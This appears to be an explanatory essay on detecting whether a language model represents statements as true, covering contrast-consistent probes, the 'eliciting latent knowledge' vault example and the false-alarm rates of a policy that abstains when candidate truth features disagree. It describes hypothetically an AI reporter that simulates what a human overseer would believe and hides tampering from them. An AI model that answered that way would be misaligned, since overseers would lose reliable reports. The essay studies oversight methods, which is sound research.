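# How often disagreement between candidate truth features would raise a flag, and what abstaining would cost

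## What does a disagreement flag compare, and why would anyone abstain?

A large language model's written answers are an imperfect guide to the information it absorbed in training. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may repeat the raters' mistaken beliefs. Some AI safety researchers therefore try to determine from a model's internal workings whether it represents a statement as true, without relying on its output or on human labels. This approach is most attractive for questions that no human can answer, because nobody could write labels for them.

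A method that searches a model for a truth feature can find more than one candidate. An internal estimate of what is true helps a model predict text, and so does an estimate of what people believe. The two agree on most questions that anyone can check. When they disagree, a cautious overseer could raise a flag and return no answer. How much usefulness is lost by abstaining depends on how often the estimates disagree, and on which questions.

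### Reading a verdict from activations

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so training a probe means choosing a direction. When the training statements are already labeled true or false, this is ordinary supervised learning.

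Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed that a probe can do useful work without the marks. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions and turns each into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of the pair is true. The method records the model's activations on both and subtracts from each the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the bare word "Yes" or "No" no longer accounts for most of the difference. It then searches for the probe $p$ that minimises

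$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$, $n$ is the number of questions, and $p$ is the probability that a statement is true. The first term penalises a statement and its negation whose probabilities fail to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by returning 0.5 for everything, and the second term makes this expensive: a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25, a pair at 0.95 and 0.05 only 0.0025.

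The formula contains no term for truth. Reversing all of a perfectly consistent probe's verdicts leaves its loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. More importantly, a feature that tracks a well-informed person's beliefs also has a low loss, because a person who believes a statement disbelieves its negation. This holds even on questions where the person is confidently wrong.

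Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with calibrated outputs) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In one test, the researchers placed a run of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because a run of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. Also, all the datasets consisted of questions that humans can answer, so a feature for truth and a feature for human opinion would score about the same on them.

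The method also works only if the model has a suitable direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the common assumption that every model has a consistent truth direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model often has too little information to support either a statement or its negation, whereas most probes place every statement on a single line from false to true.

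Label-free methods have since moved from single probes to whole sets of labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for true/false labels that avoid simple contradictions and that the model can best predict from one another, then fine-tune the model on them. The resulting model matched one trained on correct labels at spotting misconceptions and checking mathematics, and it guessed a blog author's gender with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

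These methods still find whatever is most prominent in the model, which may not be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave several of these methods political statements and a prompt that asked for factual correctness. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining many probes only partly helped.

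### Burns's plan: enumerate, then choose

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, foresaw that a capable model might contain both a feature for its own beliefs and a feature for human ones, and sketched a plan for telling them apart. The plan rests on a chain of guesses, starting with the guess that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It is useful to track whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely useful to track one particular celebrity's opinion. Critics think the number of such features could be astronomically large. If there are few, a search can list them by finding one direction with a low loss, then another that does not correlate with it, and so on. The model's own belief should be on the list, and picking it out would take very little information. Choosing between two features takes one bit, and Burns expected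 to need one to three bits in practice, though even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 features, seemed manageable.

A *trusted label* is a verdict that a statement is true or false, which the overseers have good reason to rely on. A *candidate truth feature* is a pattern in the activations that sorts statements into true and false consistently and fits the available trusted labels. The *model-knowledge candidate*, M, tracks what the model has worked out to be true. The *informed-human candidate*, H, tracks what a well-informed human would believe.

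Choosing between the candidates looks like the fragile step in Burns's plan. To distinguish M from H, Burns proposed looking at questions that only the model can answer. On these, H should be near 50/50, because a human would not know the answer, and M should be close to 0 or 1. The test is sensible, but it depends on humans being aware of their ignorance. If experts hold a firm but mistaken view, both candidates will be confident and the test cannot tell them apart. Burns also allowed for a further candidate that tracks what a misaligned AI would say, which could be confident on hard questions as well.

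### The diamond and the camera

The difficulty predates CCS. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The AI system that runs the vault considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so the obvious remedy is to add a component that answers questions, called a *reporter*, and ask it what is happening.

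If the developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer, two very different reporters would do equally well. The *direct translator* puts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a human would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions. The table shows how each reporter answers when asked whether the camera shows what is really in the room.

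| What happens | Human viewer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Yes (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Crude tampering that any viewer would spot | No (correct) | No | No |
| Tampering too subtle for any viewer | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the bottom row, which the viewer cannot label correctly. Both have identical loss on the training cases, so something other than the labels must determine which one the developers get. M and H are the features inside a model that correspond to these reporters.

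Better labels make the bottom row harder to reach, but they don't remove it. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the person who planned the tampering also writes the label. The planner exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. The planner's label exposes a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough human who checks all hundred. AI assistants could teach humans new science so that they could detect more tampering, but a reporter that simulates the better-taught human would pass too. The labels would still miss tampering that exploits facts beyond even that human's understanding, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the transistors. H stands for a *well-informed* human because a candidate that tracked a careless rater's beliefs would fail on labels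 that careful people can supply.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training procedures that judge an agent by its behaviour and have no preference among agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator is always right during training but would err in some situation outside it, such a procedure may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. In their example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. An agent that predicts the engineer's verdict then performs as well as one that predicts correctness, until someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

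The theorem does not give a probability for the bad outcome. It concerns feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out that some way of inspecting a model's internals could do better. But using trusted labels to choose among internal features runs into the same obstacle, because the features are compared by how well they fit the labels, and M and H each fit every label that both the model and the humans get right.

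The remaining labels may wrongly favor H over M. Models still make mistakes on questions that humans have settled, and on those an accurate H matches the trusted label while M does not. Questions where the model is right and informed humans are wrong get no trusted label as long as the labels come from human judgement. An overseer who kept only the candidate that best fits the labels could easily discard M.

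### Keeping every candidate

The policy under study gives up on choosing. The overseers collect candidate truth features and drop those that are inconsistent or that miss more trusted labels than honest error would explain. They keep all the rest. When a new statement comes in, they compare the verdicts of the survivors. If the verdicts agree, the overseers return the shared verdict. If not, a *disagreement flag* fires and they *abstain*, which means that they return no answer on that question. (Whether silence beats siding with one candidate depends on the stakes.)

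"Disagree" can mean two things. A *contradiction flag* fires only when one candidate classifies a statement as true and another classifies it as false. A *confidence-gap flag* also fires when one candidate is confident and another is near 50/50. Suppose M assigns 0.95 to a mathematical conjecture. Both flags fire if mathematicians firmly believe it false and H assigns 0.05, but only the confidence-gap flag fires if they have no settled view and H assigns 0.5. The confidence-gap flag therefore needs readings near 0.5 to mean "no view", and current methods are bad at producing such readings. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed truth value, the methods gave about as much confidence to their answers on the politics as on the mathematics.

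In the vault, H classifies the camera as trustworthy and M classifies it as untrustworthy, so the flag stops the plan. The policy is appealing because the overseers can act on this warning without knowing which candidate is M, as long as M is among the survivors.

The rule has a precedent in machine learning theory. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its labelled examples, answers when they all agree, and abstains otherwise. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the learner never errs, because any unanimous answer must match that of the correct hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other rule with this guarantee can answer more questions.

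The guarantee is weaker for truth features. If M survives, the policy never returns a verdict that contradicts M. But if M and H make the same mistake, the policy returns it without a flag.

The theory is less helpful for predicting how many questions get an answer. For a finite set of hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the rejected share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples. This assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. The questions of most interest here are *frontier questions*, to which no human knows the answer when they are asked, or on which expert belief is unsettled or mistaken. These come from a different source almost by definition. With infinite sets of hypotheses, any learner that guarantees zero error must in some cases reject every question.

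*Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), an early proposal to use the unanimity rule for AI safety, imagines a hundred experts who each predict how a human would answer a question. If all the experts with a good record so far give nearly the same probability, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains, receives the human's answer and uses it to update each expert's record. Abstention is temporary because each one provides a label that helps remove bad experts. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also collects new labels. It trains several classifiers that fit the known labels but differ on new data, gets labels where they differ most, and keeps the most accurate classifier.

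There is no human answer to collect on a frontier question, so the disagreement remains and the next question of the same kind raises the flag again. A policy of abstaining on flagged questions could therefore leave whole classes of questions permanently unanswered, quite possibly including the ones that made a superhuman model worth consulting.

Whether the policy is worth using depends on two quantities. The first is the *flag rate*, the share of questions on which a flag fires, and how much of it consists of *false alarms*, which come from a noisy or irrelevant candidate rather than from a difference between model knowledge and human belief. The second is how many correct answers are withheld by abstaining, compared with how many errors are prevented. Nobody has yet run the whole policy on frontier questions, so both quantities have to be estimated from derivation and from experiments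 on related problems.

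## On which questions would the flags fire, and how often if the features were perfect?

Suppose exactly two candidates remain, M and H, and neither has any noise. For any statement, M equals the probability the model would assign, and H equals the probability a well-informed human would assign. No real probe is this accurate, but the ideal case isolates the flags that come from differences between what the model knows and what humans believe. Better tools would not remove these flags. Their number depends on what humans believe, what the model has worked out, and which questions the overseers ask.

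### Settled questions, misconceptions and open questions

Questions fall into three groups. Informed humans are confident and right about *settled questions*, are confident and wrong about *misconceptions*, and have no firm view on *open questions*. The table shows which flags fire when the model is confident in the right answer.

| Question | H | M | Contradiction flag | Confidence-gap flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
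| Settled | Confident, right | Confident, right | No | No |
| Misconception | Confident, wrong | Confident, right | Yes | Yes |
| Open | Near 50/50 | Confident, right | No | Yes |

If the model lacks the answer and shares the human view, neither flag fires. In that case, both candidates are near 50/50 on an open question, so there is no verdict to return.

The bottom row shows the pattern Burns expected on questions beyond human ability and hoped to use to tell M from H. If the overseers abstain on confidence gaps, they withhold M's answer whenever this pattern appears. The flag responds to M's confidence, so it fires just the same when the model is confidently wrong about an open question.

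Beliefs that people have since abandoned provide some evidence that a real model can keep human belief apart from truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied how the language model Llama 3.3 70B represents the beliefs of historical figures such as Charles Darwin. For each figure they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A linear probe separated the two groups with 95.2% accuracy, so the model's activations carry information about what people of the time believed. This probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a truth probe for the same model (their cosine similarity was −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). The truth probe gave both groups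 similarly low scores (−1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements that people already accepted at the time).

So a candidate for Victorian belief would answer "true" about the aether and M would answer "false", which is a contradiction. But the experiment doesn't cover the case that matters here, because modern humans know that the aether does not exist, and the model presumably learned this from them. A model that separates truth from outdated belief may not separate it from the best current belief. The belief probe is also only part of an H, because the researchers trained it to sort false statements by whether people believed them, not to recognise true ones.

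*Probing the Geometry of Truth* gives a reason to doubt that flags would fire where current human belief is wrong. It argues that truth probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted belief and fact, because models learn largely by imitating human text. If a model has only that one feature, M and H are the same and no flag ever fires. Burns also suspected that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a human would call true, and that a separate feature for the model's own view would appear only in more capable models.

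The confidence-gap flag works only if H stays near 50/50 on open questions, but the second term of Burns and colleagues' CCS loss penalises outputs near 50/50, even when the model doesn't know the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that ordinary true/false probes confidently classify statements about places that do not exist. Even a reading of 0.5 is ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to classify the statement. The paper proposes a probe that outputs "true", "false" or "neither". With such a probe, overseers could define a confidence gap as "true" or "false" from one candidate and "neither" from the other. It is unclear whether a probe that learned "neither" from invented names would also apply it to an unsolved conjecture.

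### Two invented sets of 1,000 questions

Two invented sets of yes/no questions show how much the mix of questions matters. The routine set resembles everyday use. The frontier set consists of research questions, a fifth of which turn out to have a reliable human answer. The numbers in brackets count the questions on which the model is confidently right. On all the others, the model reaches the same verdict as humans, or reaches none where they have none.

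| | Settled | Misconceptions | Open | Contradiction flags | Flags with confidence gaps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine set | 940 (940) | 20 (15) | 40 (20) | 15 (1.5%) | 35 (3.5%) |
| Frontier set | 200 (200) | 150 (120) | 650 (400) | 120 (12%) | 520 (52%) |

The choice between the two flags affects only 20 questions on the routine set but 400 on the frontier set. An overseer who looks only at the overall rate could miss this difference. If nine questions in ten come from the routine set and one in ten from the frontier set, the confidence-gap flag fires on about 8% of all questions, and 62% of those flags are on frontier questions.

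These percentages don't estimate what would happen in practice. The contradiction rate is the share of questions that are misconceptions, multiplied by the share of those misconceptions that the model recognizes as false. The confidence-gap rate adds the share of questions that are open, multiplied by the share of those that the model can answer. A model that knew only what humans know would raise no flags, while an all-knowing model would raise the confidence-gap flag on every misconception and every open question, or 80% of the frontier set.

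The policy returns a wrong answer without a flag on the misconceptions that the model shares, of which there are 5 in the routine set and 30 in the frontier set.

The sets also contain two convenient assumptions. One is that the model never errs on a settled question. If it were confidently wrong on 2% of the 940 settled questions in the routine set, that would add about 19 contradiction flags to the original 15, and more than half of the total would come from the model's mistakes. H is right on these added flags, but they are not false alarms in the sense used here, because M and H really do differ.

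The other assumption is that humans are either confident or at 50/50, but experts often lean one way without being confident. A mathematician may think a conjecture 70% likely, and a contradiction flag that only compares which side of 50% each candidate falls on would treat this as "true". If human leanings on the 400 open questions that the model has answered were no better than coin tosses, such a flag would fire on 200 of them, and the contradiction rate on the frontier set would rise from 12% to 32%. A usable contradiction flag therefore needs a neutral band around 50%, and the overseers have to choose its width.

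Open questions also affect which candidates the search finds. If confident readings are 0.95 or 0.05 and the rest are 0.5, the average CCS loss on the frontier set is 0.163 for H and 0.064 for M. A strict limit on the loss could therefore discard H for correctly reading 0.5 where humans don't know the answer. This would make M easier to identify, but it would also remove the comparison the flag depends on. On the routine set, both losses are close to 0.01, so a search would have little reason to drop either.

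### How accuracy limits the flag rate

The flag rate in the invented sets follows from assumptions about which questions the model gets right. A weaker but more general result requires only each candidate's accuracy. Among yes/no questions on which both candidates give a verdict, let $a_M$ and $a_H$ be the shares that M and H get right, $b$ the share that only M gets right, and $c$ the share that only H gets right.

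When a question has only two possible answers, two candidates that are both wrong must agree. They therefore disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the flag rate is $d = b + c$. Questions that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the accuracy gap is $a_M - a_H = b - c$.

The lower limit on $d$ follows at once, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as their difference. For the upper limit, note that every question in $b$ is one of H's errors and every question in $c$ is one of M's. Hence $b \le 1 - a_H$ and $c \le 1 - a_M$, which gives $d \le 2 - a_M - a_H$. Likewise, $b$ cannot exceed $a_M$ and $c$ cannot exceed $a_H$, a constraint that matters only when the two accuracies add up to less than 1. Together:

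$$|a_M - a_H| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(a_M + a_H,\; 2 - a_M - a_H)$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived the equivalent limits on agreement in order to compare image-recognition networks with human viewers.

If M is right on 95% of the questions and H on 70%, the flag rate must be between 25% and 35%, depending on how often both are wrong on the same question.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only M right | Only H right | Both wrong | Flag rate |
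|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H also gets wrong everything that M gets wrong | 70% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Errors are independent | 66.5% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 32% |
| M and H never err on the same question | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0% | 35% |

The lowest flag rate gives the least protection. In the top row, M is right on every flagged question, so abstaining prevents none of M's errors. In the bottom row, the flags cover every error either candidate makes.

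Accuracy alone determines much of the flag rate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent deciders who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of questions, so they would raise flags on 9.5%. To remove this effect, researchers use *error consistency*, which is 0 when two deciders agree as often as independent ones would and 1 when they always agree. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) stresses that this measure cannot be high when the accuracies differ a lot. In the 95%/70% example, it is at most 0.22, even in the top row of the table. So frequent flags between a strong M and a weak H don't show that the two follow different reasoning.

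Independence is a useful reference point but probably a poor forecast. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested truth probes on pairs drawn from 15 openly available language models, using five datasets. They looked at false claims and asked how often both probes accepted the same one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates of the two probes and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of joint errors is

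$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the value for independent errors. The correlation between the probes' errors was positive in every comparison for one type of probe and in 89% for another, and averaged 36% and 48%, respectively, of the maximum that the probes' accuracies allowed. If the errors of M and H coincided to the same degree, both would be wrong on about 3% of the questions in the 95%/70% example, and the flag rate would be about 29%. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

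Those probes were on two different models, whereas M and H are features of the same model. Geirhos and colleagues found a much weaker link between the errors of human viewers and those of image-recognition networks. In two of the experiments, the errors coincided hardly more often than expected by chance. Language models learn from what people write, so they are more likely than image classifiers to inherit human mistakes. That would put the flag rate closer to its lower limit, though nobody has measured the rate for M and H.

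Overseers can count contradiction flags on frontier questions without knowing the answers, and use the flag rate to bound M's accuracy advantage over H. Since $d$ is at least as large as the accuracy gap, if 3% of the questions on which both candidates commit raise a flag, M is at most 3 percentage points more accurate than H on those questions. This bound does not apply to open questions, because H does not commit to a verdict on them.

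### Who counts as informed?

The value of H depends on how well informed we assume the human is. As an invented example, suppose people judge a set of difficult yes/no questions with 55% accuracy after ten minutes, experts reach 70% after a month, and experts who study with AI assistance reach 85%. M's accuracy stays at 95%.

| The "informed human" | Accuracy of H | Range of the flag rate | Flag rate if errors are independent |
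|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of thought | 55% | 40% to 50% | 45.5% |
| An expert's month | 70% | 25% to 35% | 32% |
| AI-assisted study | 85% | 10% to 20% | 18.5% |

The table assumes that people give a verdict on every question. If they may also say that they don't know, longer study can increase the number of contradictions. After ten minutes with a research problem, most people have no view, so a confident M triggers only the confidence-gap flag. After a month, they may firmly believe a wrong answer. If further study of the frontier set leads experts to the right answer on 150 of the 400 open questions that the model has answered, and to a firm wrong answer on 50, the total number of flags falls from 520 to 370, but the number of contradiction flags rises from 120 to 170.

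Medical trials give some idea of how far AI assistance can raise human accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, participants averaged 75% on diagnostic cases with traditional resources, 82% when they gave their own assessment before seeing an AI system's, and 85% when the system went first. The system alone scored 90%. If these scores were accuracies on yes/no questions, the assistance would cut the lowest possible flag rate from 15% to between 5% and 8%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without assistance and 75% with it.

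Access to a model does not always help this much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unassisted group, so an H based on the assisted physicians would still have scored about 14 points below the model.

The gap can also shrink without people understanding the questions any better. People who study with an AI system may adopt its answers, including the wrong ones, so that H matches M only because they deferred to the model. The flag rate then falls, and so does the chance of catching the model's mistakes. For oversight, "AI-assisted" should probably mean that people have checked the arguments and could reject them.

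Teaching also has limits. Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining everything a model has learned could take much more computation than training the model did. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If they are right, even the best-taught humans would not understand some of what M tracks, given any realistic amount of computation, and the flags on those questions would persist.

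Equally well-informed people also disagree with each other. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) gives about 80% as a typical rate of agreement between human experts, even in medicine. If two experts disagree on 20% of a set of yes/no questions, M has to contradict one of them on each of those questions, so its disagreement rate averaged over the two experts is at least 10%. An H that tracked the pooled opinion of experts could avoid these contradictions by moving toward 50/50 on contested questions, but a confident M would then trigger the confidence-gap flag.

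### What happens as models improve and humans catch up

A better model makes fewer mistakes on settled questions, which lowers $c$, and sees through more misconceptions, which raises $b$. With H fixed at 70%, the possible range of the contradiction rate narrows as M improves:

| Accuracy of M | Range of the flag rate | Share of flags on which M is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% to 60% | 50% |
| 95% | 25% to 35% | 86% to 100% |
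| 99% | 29% to 31% | 97% to 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

As AI improves, the flag rate settles at the share of questions that humans get wrong, and it can fall further only if human beliefs change. When M is very accurate, a contradiction with it is almost always a human error. Overseers could use this only if they knew which candidate was M and had reason to trust its accuracy on the questions at hand. Confidence-gap flags, by contrast, can keep increasing until they cover every open question, since each one that the model answers confidently adds a flag.

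Human learning would instead lower the flag rates. Once people have checked and accepted a model's discovery, the question is settled and H should agree with M. If people learned half of what only the model knew in the frontier set, 60 misconceptions and 200 open questions would become settled, and the two flag rates would fall by half, to 6% and 26%.

This effect may be delayed, because H is a feature of a trained model and reflects human belief as the model last learned of it. The flag may keep firing on questions that humans have already settled until the developers retrain the model on newer text or supply the new findings in the prompt.

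Overseers will also stop asking about settled questions and turn to new ones. The flag rate on these new questions therefore depends on whether models gain knowledge faster than people learn it from them. Abstaining slows that learning, because people can't check or absorb an answer that the policy withholds.

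## How many flags would be false alarms?

The flag rates so far assume noiseless candidates. Real candidates have errors, and an error in any of them can raise a flag even when M and H should agree. The more candidates the overseers keep, the more often this happens.

Suppose $k$ candidates aim at the same correct verdicts, and each errs independently on a share $e$ of yes/no questions. No flag fires if they are all right, which has probability $(1-e)^k$, or all wrong, which has probability $e^k$. The flag rate is therefore

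$$1-(1-e)^k-e^k$$

If each candidate has an error rate of 5%, disagreement raises a flag 9.5% of the time with two candidates, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. All these flags are false alarms, because the candidates differ only in their noise.

The number of candidates matters much more here than in Burns's plan. Burns thought choosing among 1,024 candidates was manageable because it takes only ten bits of information, but if an overseer keeps all of them, a mistake in any one can cause a false alarm.

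| Bits of remaining choice | Candidates kept | Flag rate at 1% error | At 5% error | At 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 18.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 8 | 8% | 34% | 83% |
| 4 | 16 | 15% | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An error rate of 20% is not pessimistic for current methods, since CCS averaged only 71% accuracy in its original tests.

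False alarms make up a larger share of flags when real disagreements are rare. In the invented routine set of 1,000 questions, perfect features raised 15 contradiction flags. If M and H each had 5% independent noise, about 94 of the other 985 questions would also raise a flag, and 87% of all flags would be false alarms. With the same noise, the 350 questions in the frontier set on which humans have a firm view would raise about 22 false alarms and 109 real flags. The high share of false alarms in the routine set is somewhat less of a problem because people can usually answer those questions themselves.

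### When candidates make the same mistakes

Candidates from the same model probably don't err independently, because they use the same activations and a confusingly worded question may cause errors in all of them. Shared mistakes lower the flag rate because they raise no flag, but the size of the drop depends on how the mistakes are shared among the candidates.

The next table compares three cases, all with a 5% error rate. In the "partly copied" column, all candidates give the same verdict on 47% of questions and err independently on the rest. In the last column, all mistakes fall on the hardest tenth of the questions, where each candidate is right half the time.

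| Candidates kept | Independent errors | Partly copied errors | Errors only on the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 18% | 10% |
| 16 | 56% | 29% | 10% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 53% | 10% |

If mistakes occur only on hard questions, the flag rate cannot exceed the share of hard questions, however many candidates there are. The correlation between any two candidates' errors is about 0.47 in both of the last two columns, so measuring pairs of candidates is not enough to predict the flag rate for a large set. That correlation is close to the higher of the two averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for probes on different models.

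Overseers could also require two dissenting candidates before raising a flag. With eight candidates and 5% independent errors, this cuts the rate of false alarms from 34% to about 6%. However, M may be the only candidate that detects a problem, and the policy would then raise no flag in a case it is meant to catch.

### How many candidates would a search find?

Burns guessed that models have only a few truth-like features, but a commenter on Burns's 2022 post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge ..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, argued that the number could be exponentially large. For example, a model might store $d$ facts in $d$ neurons. Stating a fact sets its neuron to +1, denying it sets the neuron to −1, and the other neurons stay at 0. Each of the $2^d$ ways to give the neurons weights of +1 or −1 then produces a perfectly consistent direction, because it always gives opposite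 verdicts on a statement and its negation.

Under a policy that keeps every candidate, the overseers would abstain on every question they had not already answered. A trusted label on one fact fixes the weight of one neuron and leaves all the others free, so half of the surviving directions classify any fact without a trusted label as true and half classify it as false.

The commenter doubted that real networks store facts this way, but thought they might store *groups* of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. A direction could combine these groups freely, and one trusted label per group would be enough to determine that group's weight. Only groups where humans can't label anything would raise flags, and these would probably include much of the frontier.

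Another commenter replied that a network cannot contain exponentially many features, because its parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. By this argument, the number of features grows at most roughly as $d^2 \log d$, where $d$ is the width of the network. The two were partly counting different things. The objector was counting every direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the network computes it for any purpose, while the other commenter was counting distinct things that the network represents. A further suggestion was that a model can't compute more "useful and different" things than it has parameters, though much depends on what counts as different.

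*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports the objection on one point. It proves that about $s^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store $m$ features that a linear probe can read, if at most $s$ of them are active at once. For a fixed $s$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But the theorem doesn't establish that a model would fill that capacity, or that many of the stored features would look like truth.

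Even the more cautious bound does little to prevent false alarms. For a network 4,096 neurons wide, $d^2$ alone is about 17 million. Picking one of that many candidates takes only 24 bits, but keeping them all would be unworkable unless nearly all gave the same verdicts.

### Twenty directions, or one feature twenty times?

Two directions that classify every statement the same way never produce a flag, so the number of directions matters less than how often they disagree. Fabien Roger's experiments in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) are the most direct evidence on this. Roger ran CCS repeatedly on two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and required each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first direction to 91% for the second.

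Roger also found that combinations of these directions often worked well. If each of the twenty can be included or left out, there are about a million combinations. Choosing among them takes at least 20 bits, compared with Burns's one to three.

One of the CCS paper's authors replied that the twenty directions might all represent a single feature. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them. Roger had also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to roughly chance accuracy. The CCS author took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature.

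Alex Mennen gave an example of how both findings can hold. Suppose a model stores the same quantity many times, each time with a little separate noise. Every copy makes a good probe, and the copies are perpendicular to one another, yet subtracting their average removes the shared information from all of them. Such candidates would disagree only on statements near the boundary between true and false, so the false-alarm rate would stay low however many copies the search found, much as in the last column of the table on shared errors.

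Roger measured the accuracy of the twenty probes but not how often their verdicts differed, which the CCS author also wanted to know. Accuracy only loosely limits disagreement, since two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time may disagree on anything from 1% to 17% of questions. If twenty probes each erred independently on 8% of questions, their disagreements would raise a flag on 81%. Mennen's picture seems closer to the truth than independence, but checking this would be easy, and overseers would learn more about false alarms from the answer than from a count of directions.

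The commenter who made the exponential argument also proposed a way to avoid listing the candidates. For each new input, the overseers would search for the most consistent candidate that classifies it differently from inputs known to be good. If they found one, they would treat the input as suspect. This is another form of the disagreement flag, and it would give some unnecessary warnings but never miss one that M would give. It also needs a way to exclude arbitrary candidates without excluding M, such as preferring simple or prominent features. Without such a filter, every unlabeled input in the example with one fact per neuron would be suspect, because a perfectly consistent candidate that disagrees always exists.

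A stricter test of logical consistency could remove some false alarms. Another commenter suggested checking whether a candidate that labels "P" and "P implies Q" as true also labels "Q" as true. Most arbitrary patterns of weights would fail this test, but M and H should usually pass it, so they could still be compared.

### Candidates that track something other than truth

Besides noise, false alarms can arise when a candidate accurately tracks something other than truth. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of dividing a set of questions into "yes" and "no", some probe has a CCS loss of zero. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can do this, so they also ran experiments.

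In one experiment, the word "banana" was added to half of the question pairs and "shed" to the other half. CCS often learned to tell the two words apart instead of truth from falsehood. Because CCS rewards opposite verdicts on the two statements in a pair, and both end with the same word, the probe had to combine the word with the answer. It accepted "Yes" and rejected "No" on "banana" questions, and did the reverse on "shed" questions.

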